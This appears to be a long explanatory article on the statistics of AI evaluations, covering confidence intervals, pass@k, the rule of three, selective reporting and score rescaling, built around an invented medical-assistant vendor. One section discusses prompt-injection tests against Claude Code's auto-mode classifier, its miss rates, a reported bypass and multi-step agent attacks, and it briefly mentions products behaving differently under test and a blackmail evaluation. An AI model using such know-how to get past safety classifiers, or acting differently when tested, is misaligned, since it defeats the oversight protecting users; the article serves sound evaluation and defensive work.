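The exact interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson, comes directly from the probability of each possible number of passes. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which pass rates are plausible, then updates it with the data. If the evaluator treats all pass rates as equally likely before seeing the data, the interval comes from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures.

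For a system that passes 19 of 20 independent scenarios, the four methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Exact | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 76.2% to 98.8% |

The last three differ by about a point, while the first overstates the lower end by at least nine points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, each of which takes one line of code.

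A better formula doesn't fix the problem of repeats. The Wilson interval for 352 of 400 is 84.4% to 90.8%, almost the same as the usual one. A reasonable shortcut is to put the effective sample size of 73 into the Wilson formula, which gives about 79% to 94%. For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried. Miller's correction for related questions gave too little coverage when there were few groups. With 40 scenarios, any of these intervals is approximate, and the hospital perhaps need not worry about the last percentage point.

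### Comparing two products

Suppose a rival's product passes 79% of its trials on the same 40 scenarios, and each product's score has a standard error of about 4 points. The separate intervals are roughly 80% to 96% and 71% to 87%. Because they overlap, a buyer might conclude that the test can't distinguish the products.

That would be a mistake, because the two products took the same test. Both will probably struggle with the same hard scenarios, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the hospital subtracts one product's pass rate from the other's on each scenario. The standard error of the difference is:

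√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two products' results across scenarios. If r is 0, as it would be for two unrelated sets of scenarios, the standard error is 5.7 points and the 9-point lead has an interval from −2 to 20. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 4 points and the interval is 1 to 17. The first product is then ahead by more than luck would easily explain. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, but the buyer needs both products' results on each scenario to get it.

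When each product has run each scenario once, Mustahsan and colleagues suggest McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the products disagree. If 20 out of 200 scenarios passed only with product A and 8 passed only with product B, the test statistic is (|20 − 8| − 1)² / (20 + 8) = 4.3, which exceeds the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Headline scores that look clearly separate can also mislead. In Zhou and colleagues' coding leaderboard, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent entries were too close to separate once the intervals allowed for repeated runs, including all of the top three. Miller gives a fictional example in which a model called Galleon beats its rival on one test and loses on two, but only the win is statistically significant.

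Small tests can detect only large differences. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest detectable gap is 7.5 points even with ten runs of each question. A vendor's two-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that its model is better.

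A ranking of products may also differ from a ranking of the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and scored the reliability of each ranking from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because different models do better in different harnesses. Adding tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.1. A hospital choosing between finished products can mostly ignore this, but one choosing a model to build on would need to see its results in several harnesses.

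### Scores based on several attempts

Some announcements report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. The average pass rate alone is not enough to calculate either, because both depend on how failures are spread across scenarios.

The vendor's invented records show this for k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from a scenario's ten. In each of the eight mixed scenarios, four runs passed, so 100 of those choices include at least one pass and 4 are all passes. Averaging over all 40 scenarios gives a pass@3 of 96.7% and a pass^3 of 80.7%. If every scenario instead had the same 88% chance of passing on each run, pass@3 would be 99.8% and pass^3 would be 68%.

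This counting method needs at least k runs per scenario. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tried to estimate results for 60 attempts from five. Plugging the observed pass rates into the formulas gave average errors of 13 to 15 points. A statistical model of how success rates vary across tasks cut these to between 1.4 and 6.6 points. But with 30 tasks and five runs each, the model's intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, so a pass@60 score estimated from such a test deserves little weight.

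A best-of-n score sounds similar, but after the system produces n answers, some rule, such as another model's rating, picks the one to submit. A pass@k score is in effect a best-of-n score with a rule that always picks a correct answer if there is one. That may be realistic for a programmer who can run tests on each attempt, but a patient who asks about a drug three times can't know which reply to believe. The hospital should therefore ignore pass@k and look at single attempts, or at pass^k if the product must be right every time.

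A system can also use several attempts for majority voting, submitting its most common answer. Epoch AI points out that developers could inflate their GPQA Diamond scores this way, but found no evidence that they had. Averaging scores across runs doesn't inflate them, and Epoch AI describes averages of 8 to 32 runs as usual for tests like GPQA Diamond.

### More scenarios or more repeats

A buyer who pays for testing should generally spend the money on more scenarios before more runs of each one. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 trials, assuming that results vary much more between scenarios than between runs of the same scenario. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 scenarios forty times each. In Zhou and colleagues' data, even unlimited repeats of the same scenarios would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median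 model.

This advice changes if scenarios are expensive. A clinician has to write each one and check it, while a repeat costs only computing and grading. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per scenario is:

√(within-scenario variance / between-scenario variance × cost of a scenario / cost of a run)

In the invented records, the two variances are about equal, so the best number of runs per scenario depends only on the costs. If a new scenario costs the hospital $500 and a graded run costs $20, the best number is √(500/20) = √25, or five runs. Precision changes slowly around this value, so the hospital doesn't need to match it exactly.

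Two or three runs per scenario are worthwhile in any case, because a single run can't show how consistent the system is. More runs also help in a paired comparison when the list of scenarios is fixed. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowered the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Once every available scenario has been used, varying the wording may be more useful than repeating the same wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to spend a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used more questions first and then varied the instructions.

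An evaluator can also use incoming results to decide which tasks to repeat. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between new coding tasks and repeats, and got intervals typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, stops testing a scenario once its estimate is precise enough. In a test with 200 scenarios and ten planned runs of each, this removed 57% to 97% of the trials without changing the overall conclusions. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, because a vendor that stops when it likes the score will get an inflated one.

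If the hospital can pay for 100 more trials of the invented product, using them to repeat the same 40 scenarios would raise the effective sample size from 73 to 74. Running the 20 missing scenarios five times each would raise it to about 106, provided their results are about as consistent as the others.

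## What zero failures can show

The other number in the invented launch post, zero critical failures in 400 trials, needs a different calculation because the usual interval has zero width when there are no failures. A product that failed once in every 10,000 uses would still have about a 96% chance of completing 400 trials without a failure. The hospital therefore has to work out how often the product could fail and still have a reasonable chance of producing this result.

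### The rule of three

Suppose the product fails critically in a share p of its uses, and the trials are independent. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To get a version for mental arithmetic, take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so:

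p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons have the same problem as the hospital, because a surgeon who has never had a disaster with a new operation may not have done it often enough to see one. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. They stated the rule for samples larger than 30.

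| Clean independent trials | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Failures in a million uses at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | About 95,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 400 | 0.746% | 0.75% | About 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | About 100 |

The last column shows a worst case that is still consistent with the data, not a prediction. A product with 400 clean trials might fail 7,500 times in a million uses, 50 times, or never.

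Online calculators often show a higher bound for the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the interval can only err at the upper end, so it gives 97.5% confidence. At that level the rule becomes 3.7/n, and the bound for 400 trials is 0.92%. A vendor who quotes 0.75% and a critic who quotes 0.92% could therefore be reporting the same result at different confidence levels.

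The difference between zero failures and one is also smaller than it sounds. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, or 1.2% for 400 trials, and with two it is about 6.3/n. A vendor that found two failures in 5,000 trials could therefore claim a bound of 0.13%, much lower than the 0.75% for zero failures in 400 trials. Zero failures would still make the better headline, so a vendor that wants to report no failures has a reason to keep its test small.

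### The bound for the invented vendor

The hospital gets very different bounds from the same 400 trials, depending on what it assumes about them.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 400 independent trials, perfect grader | 0.75% of uses |
| 400 independent trials, grader catches 80% of critical failures | 0.93% of uses |
| Effective sample size of 73, perfect grader | About 4% of uses |
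| 40 independent scenarios, perfect grader | 7.2% of scenarios |

The effective sample size of 73 relies on a correlation of 0.5 between runs, which the hospital estimated from failures of the full rubric. Critical failures may be more or less correlated than that, but the hospital can't estimate their correlation from this test because no critical failures occurred.

It is safer to assume that any critical failures all come from a few blind spots. Suppose the product mishandles one drug interaction every time it comes up. The hospital then learns no more from running a scenario about that interaction ten times than from running it once. With zero failures in only 40 scenarios, such blind spots could still affect up to 7.2% of the situations the hospital cares about. If a blind spot caused a failure in only half of the runs, ten runs would almost certainly expose it, so the bound would still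 be 7.2% of scenarios but only 3.6% of uses. If it caused a failure in one run out of ten, the bounds would be 11% of scenarios and 1.1% of uses. The hospital doesn't know which case is closest to the truth, so the cautious figure is 7.2% of uses, or 72,000 in a million.

A grader that misses failures makes a clean result easier to get. If it catches 80% of critical failures, it detects them at a rate of 0.8p, so the upper bound on p rises from 0.746% to 0.746% / 0.8 = 0.93%. For a grader that caught only 27%, like the worst one in the red-teaming comparison by Wan and colleagues, the bound would be 2.8%. The vendor can't measure its grader's sensitivity on the product's own critical failures if it hasn't found any. It can instead have clinicians write transcripts with known critical failures, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the grader catches. Invented failures may be easier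 to spot than real ones, though, so this test could overestimate the grader's sensitivity.

None of these bounds covers the 20 scenarios that the vendor dropped. They also hold only if the product behaves in a test as it would with patients. The possibility that it doesn't is a separate reason to doubt some perfect scores, including those Anthropic reports on a test of blackmail.

### One clean campaign out of five

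The rule of three also assumes that the vendor ran a single planned campaign of 400 trials and would have reported any result. A product that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 13% chance (0.995^400) of completing 400 independent trials without a failure. If the vendor runs five such campaigns, the chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.995^400)^5, or about 51%.

| True failure rate | Chance that one campaign of 400 is clean | Chance that at least one of five is clean |
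|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 51% |
| 0.75% | 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

A vendor that announced only the clean campaign would be telling the truth about those 400 trials. But a buyer who saw all five campaigns would expect about ten failures in 2,000 trials and estimate a failure rate near 0.5%. If the hospital learns only that the vendor picked one clean campaign out of five, it should raise its upper bound on the failure rate from 0.75% to about 1.1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that at least one of five campaigns is clean.

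Waiting for a clean streak has the same effect. If the vendor keeps testing until it has 400 clean trials in a row, it will get them eventually, whatever the failure rate. A product that fails 0.5% of the time would need about 1,285 trials on average.

In practice, a vendor will probably fix the product after each failure and run the test again. A responsible developer should do this, and the earlier failures may be weak evidence about the repaired product. But after several rounds of repairs, a clean run on the same scenarios mostly shows that the vendor has fixed the failures those scenarios exposed. Putting a bound on the failure rate in other situations requires testing the product on new scenarios.

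So the hospital should ask the vendor to list every campaign it ran on this test, including abandoned ones, with the date, product version and number of failures for each. It should also ask what rule the vendor used to decide when to stop testing, and whether it set that rule in advance.

Some statistical methods let a tester look at the results after every trial and stop at any point. In one, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets on every trial that the failure rate is below 1%. Each clean trial adds 1% to the bettor's money, and each failure takes away 99% of it. If the true rate is 1% or more, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however many trials are run. If the balance does reach $20, the tester can stop and claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Without any failures this takes about 300 trials, the same number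 as the rule of three gives. The 5% limit no longer holds if the bettor can start again with a new dollar after a failure, as a vendor does when it throws away a bad campaign and runs another.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this betting method to bound a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. This chance matters because a developer can often fix or plan for failures it has already seen. The developer keeps testing until the bound falls below a threshold it chose beforehand. The method requires test tasks that resemble real use, or a correction for a known difference between the two. Someone also has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. A vendor that counts every dosing error as the same kind of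 failure will reach its threshold sooner than one that treats each drug separately.

### Zero successful attacks in 720

In August 2026, Anthropic published a real claim much like the invented one. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer, and users previously approved each one. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its plans, it also announced the results of a test it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs.

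Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Trajectory Labs kept hidden from Anthropic and ran ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attacks succeeded, which works out to 42 out of 720.

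The upper bound on each Claude model's failure rate would be 0.42% if all 720 trials were independent, but it is 4.1% if we count only the 72 scenarios. Zero failures across three models doesn't make the bound three times as tight, because all three faced the same scenarios.

The 4.1% for Claude is a worst case and Codex's 5.83% is an estimate, so comparing them directly doesn't show that the products are close. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three can lead to this kind of mismatch when decision-makers compare a zero with a non-zero result. Both products were given the same test, so it is fairer to compare them on the scenarios where their results differed. Codex's 42 failures must have come from at least five scenarios, since each had only ten runs. If Codex and a Claude model were equally vulnerable, the chance that Codex would do worse in all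 five would be 1 in 32, and smaller if the failures came from more scenarios. Codex therefore very probably did worse on this kind of attack.

The zero is much weaker evidence about auto mode itself. Trajectory Labs also tested the Claude models with permission checks turned off, and the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That is consistent with two successes in 2,160 runs, if each of the three models ran the full set. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the runs without it. Most of the resistance in this test came from the models, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for auto mode to stop. OpenAI's reviewer had more to stop, since the success rate against Sol was 19.03% without it.

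Other tests in the same announcement gave auto mode more to catch, and it missed some of it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw and missed 116, while the testers themselves caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so 7% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. But a buyer who remembers only the zero would underestimate how often auto mode misses something.

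Anthropic disclosed several limits on the Trajectory Labs result. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to it. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July, and OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer that could change the comparison. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, so Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying model, not everything that might protect a user. It also says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

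These disclosures are good, and better than the invented vendor's, but they leave out the results for each scenario and whether there were earlier campaigns. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection.

### Attackers don't choose at random

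*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that less than three weeks after the announcement, an outside researcher used an attack that was not in the set and succeeded in most of a handful of runs. However, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour to be working as designed.

This is consistent with the zero. The rule of three describes future cases that come from the same source as the test cases. That is reasonable to assume about patients asking a medical assistant questions, because they don't pick questions to make it fail, but attackers do. Suppose one attack in 10,000 works against a product. A random sample of 720 attacks would miss all the working ones about 93% of the time, and the upper bound of 0.42% would be correct for the average over all attacks. But an attacker who found a working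 attack would reuse it, and might succeed nearly every time.

Attackers with no special insight can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If the success rate per attempt were at the upper bound of 0.42%, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

When an attack has several steps, what a clean test record can show depends on whether the attacker keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through a four-step task in which an AI agent tried each step ten times in testing and never succeeded. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the steps it has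 completed, the number falls to only 10.

Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which their test can't check. It requires that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the chance of success at a step is no higher than it was in testing. A limit on the average isn't enough, because if one attacker in a hundred has a method that always works, the average success rate on a first attempt can be as low as 1% while that attacker gets through every step.

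The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, ran experiments on hijacking AI agents and concluded that such evaluations need to be adaptive. In an adaptive test, the attackers see how the product responds and change their approach. Zero failures against skilled attackers who had two weeks to break the product is much more convincing than zero failures on a fixed list of attacks. But no formula converts that result into a failure rate. The result depends on who the attackers were, what they could see and how long they tried, so a vendor should report all three with the score.

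A fixed test is still useful for comparing products and for noticing when an update makes one worse. The hypothetical vendor's 60 scenarios may also suit the hospital if it is mainly concerned about failures with ordinary patients rather than with saboteurs.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even without an attacker, showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of trials. To show that a product fails less than once in a million uses, a vendor would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The hospital might accept one failure in 10,000 uses, which would take about 30,000 such trials to show. At the $20 per graded run assumed earlier, those trials would cost $600,000. If each trial needs its own scenario, writing the scenarios at $500 each would add $15 million.

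Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the classic version of this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered requirements such as one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft software. Under the rule of three, showing that software meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also pointed out that if a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and a system runs for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50%. For the hospital, 400 clean independent trials therefore give about an even chance that the next 400 will be clean too.

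Companies are using AI systems at a scale where rare failures matter. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties".

Researchers are looking for ways to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur by chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that devotes more of the testing to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and accounts for this so that the final estimate isn't inflated. The method uses signals from inside the model, which are available to a vendor but usually not to an outside tester. Another approach breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare stages, estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next,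 and multiplies the results. Both approaches could let a vendor estimate a failure rate when ordinary testing finds no failures, but the buyer would then have to trust a more complicated calculation.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in large deployments from much smaller tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply one time in 5,000. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without seeing the model write that answer.

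Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The forecast assumes that these extremes grow in a regular way. In an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. If p is the probability, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, when the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a quarter with each further tenfold increase. It is then 5.18 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.56%, and 3.89 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 2.1%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

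They tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Of the forecasts about 90,000 queries based on 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across all the test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. Those are impressive results for predicting events that never occurred in the tests, but for a hospital, a factor of ten could be the difference between one critical failure a month and one every three days.

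The method also makes some large assumptions. The test queries have to come from the same source as the deployment queries, which Jones and colleagues arranged by drawing both from one large set. Their simulated attackers didn't learn from the model's answers, though real ones do. The largest deployment they checked was about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking against billions of queries would have cost too much. They believe the trend would continue beyond that, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

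The hypothetical vendor couldn't use this method with the data it has. Ten clean runs of a scenario can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 50 from one in 5,000, so there is no trend to fit. The vendor would need many more scenarios, and either thousands of runs of the riskiest ones or a way to calculate the chance of a critical failure directly. Direct calculation works best when the failure is a specific sentence, but a medical assistant can word dangerous advice in many different ways.

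### When earlier evidence can tighten the bound

A vendor might object that the rule of three ignores earlier evidence about its product, such as thousands of trials passed by a previous version or years of use without serious complaints. A Bayesian bound can include such evidence in its prior, the starting assumption about which failure rates are plausible.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should build what they already know into the prior. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. For 400 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of about 0.75%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.48%. They also warn that an upper bound can do harm when people use it in later calculations, and say it is "better to be candid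 than conservative". If the hospital wants to know how many critical failures to expect, the average of the plausible rates is a better guide than the worst of them. With the equally-likely prior, that average is about 0.25%, a third of the upper bound.

Suppose the previous version of the invented product passed 1,600 independent trials of the same kind without a critical failure. If the hospital counts those trials in full, it has 2,000 clean trials and a bound of 0.15%. If it counts each as half a trial because the new version is different, it has the equivalent of 1,200 and a bound of 0.25%.

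The hospital can justify giving credit for the earlier trials only if they used the same definition of a critical failure and similar scenarios, and if it believes that the changes to the product didn't introduce new failures. It also needs to see all the earlier campaigns, including those that went badly. An honest prior can also raise the bound. If similar products have failed critically about 2% of the time, and the hospital gives that experience the weight of 100 trials, the bound for the vendor's 400 clean trials rises to about 0.95%.

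A vendor will choose a prior that favours its product, so the hospital should choose its own, preferably before it sees the new result. It can also calculate the bound under both a sceptical prior and a generous one. If it would buy the product under both, it doesn't need to decide which prior is right.

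## How a raw result becomes a score out of 100

The 97 in the launch post is the product's 88% pass rate converted to a scale that the vendor chose. This need not be dishonest, since many respectable tests also use rescaled results, but the hospital can't interpret the 97 until it knows which scale the vendor used.

### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

Most rescaling follows one formula:

normalised score = 100 × (raw result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

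The floor is the raw result that becomes 0, and the ceiling is the one that becomes 100. If the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, a raw percentage doesn't change. Other common floors are the score from random guessing and the score of a baseline system, such as an older or simpler product. The ceiling may instead be human performance or the best earlier result.

Suppose a basic chatbot passed 60% of trials on the invented methodology and the best earlier product passed 89%. The vendor could report its 88% in at least three ways.

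| Floor | Ceiling | Score | What the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (every trial passed) | 88 | What share of trials did the product pass? |
| 60 (basic chatbot) | 100 | 70 | How far did it get from the chatbot to perfection? |
| 60 | 89 (best earlier product) | 97 | How far did it get from the chatbot to the best earlier product? |

All three are correct. The 97 makes the vendor's product sound closer to perfect than it was, because 100 on that scale is the score of a product that failed 11% of the time, and the vendor's product did slightly worse. A reader who knew only the 97 couldn't tell whether the product fell short in 3% of trials (the first scale), 1.2% (the second) or 12% (the third).

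A narrow scale also magnifies differences. With 29 points between floor and ceiling, a raw lead of 3 points becomes a lead of 10. The effect of luck grows by the same factor, so the 80% to 96% interval for the raw result becomes roughly 71 to 122.

The best earlier result is an especially awkward ceiling because it can change. If another company's product passes 95% of the scenarios next month, the vendor's score falls from 97 to 80, although its own product is the same. The vendor also left out 20 of the 60 scenarios. If the chatbot and the earlier product ran all 60, the anchors come from a different test than the vendor's result, and the vendor's score on all 60 could be anywhere from −5 to 110.

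For comparisons, the hospital should use the anchors in the published methodology, because other vendors' scores use them and not the vendor's own scale. If the methodology reports plain pass rates, a rival that announces 90 has beaten the vendor's 88, even though 90 looks worse than the 97 on the vendor's own scale. That scale may still be useful for questions that don't involve comparing vendors.

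### Why normalise at all

Normalising is useful when the same raw score means different things on different tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, runs one multiple-choice test with four options per question and another with ten. A score of 40% is closer to guesswork on the four-option test, where guessing gets 25%, than on the ten-option test, where guessing gets 10%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the two results become 20 and 33.

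Some results aren't percentages at all. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects that takes up 15% of the index, Artificial Analysis calculates an Elo rating, a measure from chess that rises when a competitor wins head-to-head comparisons. Adding an Elo rating of 1,400 to a pass rate of 60% would be meaningless, so the company first converts it with this formula:

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The floor is therefore 500 and the ceiling is 2,500. "Clamp" means anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The company assigns OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, an Elo of 1,000, which converts to a score of 25 out of 100.

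These anchors change how much the test affects the index. A lead of 85 Elo points is worth 4.25 points out of 100 on this test, and about 0.6 of a point on the index. If the ceiling were 1,500 instead of 2,500, the same lead would be worth twice as much, although the test's official weight would still be 15%.

### When the average depends on the reference

Some comparisons use no floor and instead divide each product's scores by those of a reference product. The winner can then depend on which product is the reference. Suppose system A scores 2 and 8 on two tests, and system B scores 4 on both.

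| Reference | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 and 1, average 1 | 2 and 0.5, average 1.25 |
| System B | 0.5 and 2, average 1.25 | 1 and 1, average 1 |

Whichever system is not the reference looks 25% better, so a vendor could divide by its rival's scores and announce that its own product was 25% better on average. The rival could use the same data to make the same claim about its own product.

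In 1986, Fleming and Wallace described this problem for computer benchmarks in *How not to lie with statistics* and recommended the geometric mean. For two tests, this means multiplying the scores and taking the square root. Systems A and B both get √16 = 4, and they tie whichever one is the reference.

But two systems with the same geometric mean aren't necessarily equally useful. If the scores were the seconds two computers took on a pair of jobs, A would take 10 seconds in total and B would take 8. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, which is a problem in AI testing because models often score zero on a new test.

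Averaging scores with fixed anchors avoids this problem because the anchors don't change with the products being compared. The winner can still depend on the weights. On the unscaled scores, A beats B by 5 to 4 if both tests count equally, but loses if the first test counts for more than two thirds of the total. There may be no correct weights, since buyers want different things. Artificial Analysis gives both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 on version 4.3 of its index, but Fable does better on the office projects and Astra does better on work in a computer terminal.

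### What an average can hide

The invented vendor's product passed only four of ten runs on eight of the 40 scenarios. If those eight were the overdose scenarios, the product would handle overdoses correctly 40% of the time, and its average would still be 88%. The hospital needs the pass rate for each type of scenario to notice this.

Safety indexes have the same problem. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of behaviours as different as answering dangerous biology questions and being overconfident. It runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. A model that scored 20 on every test would get 20, but so would a model that scored 4 on five tests and 100 on the sixth. Someone worried about what the sixth test measures would need to look at its score instead of the index.

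Some tests give a task no credit after a serious mistake. AutomationBench-AA has 657 simulated business tasks, each with goals to achieve and guardrails that the system must not violate, such as leaving certain records alone. If the system violates a guardrail, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of goals achieved. Astra averaged 68.5%, but it achieved every goal without violating a guardrail on only 41.6% of tasks. The second figure matters more to a business that needs the whole job done.

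Even a zero on one task barely changes the average. If a system did a task perfectly and then deleted a customer's files, the zero for that violation would lower its test score by 1/657 of the total, or about 0.15 points. Because the test makes up 5% of the index, the index would fall by less than 0.01 points. Rare, severe failures need a separate count, so the invented vendor deserves some credit for reporting critical failures separately from its score of 97.

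### ARC-AGI-3's human scale

On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the ceiling is human performance. The raw result for a level is the number of actions the system took, and fewer is better. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score for a completed level as:

level score = min(1, h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15. The total score is the average over all games.

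ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions because it thought an unsquared score gave too much credit for wasteful play. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% instead of 50%. A total score of 25% could mean that a system finished every game with twice the human number of actions, or that it matched human efficiency in a quarter of the games and completed no levels in the rest. These are very different abilities, so a reader also needs to know how many levels the system completed.

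At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of about ten people who tried each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because on at least one level an early choice could lock a player out of the shortest route. ARC Prize has since moved the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that a strong player could make up for a poor score on one level. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a new harness on the games, gives the current formula for a level's score as min(1.15, (h/a)²).

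Changing the baseline can make a large difference on a single level. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person took 14, the score of a system that took 20 would rise from 25% to 49%. ARC Prize estimated the overall effect at only about half a percentage point, but that was still large for AI models at the time, since the best one had scored 0.37% at the launch in March 2026.

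ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, but the paper's 20 April version still gives the old rule. Someone who followed the paper carefully could therefore get a different score from the official one.

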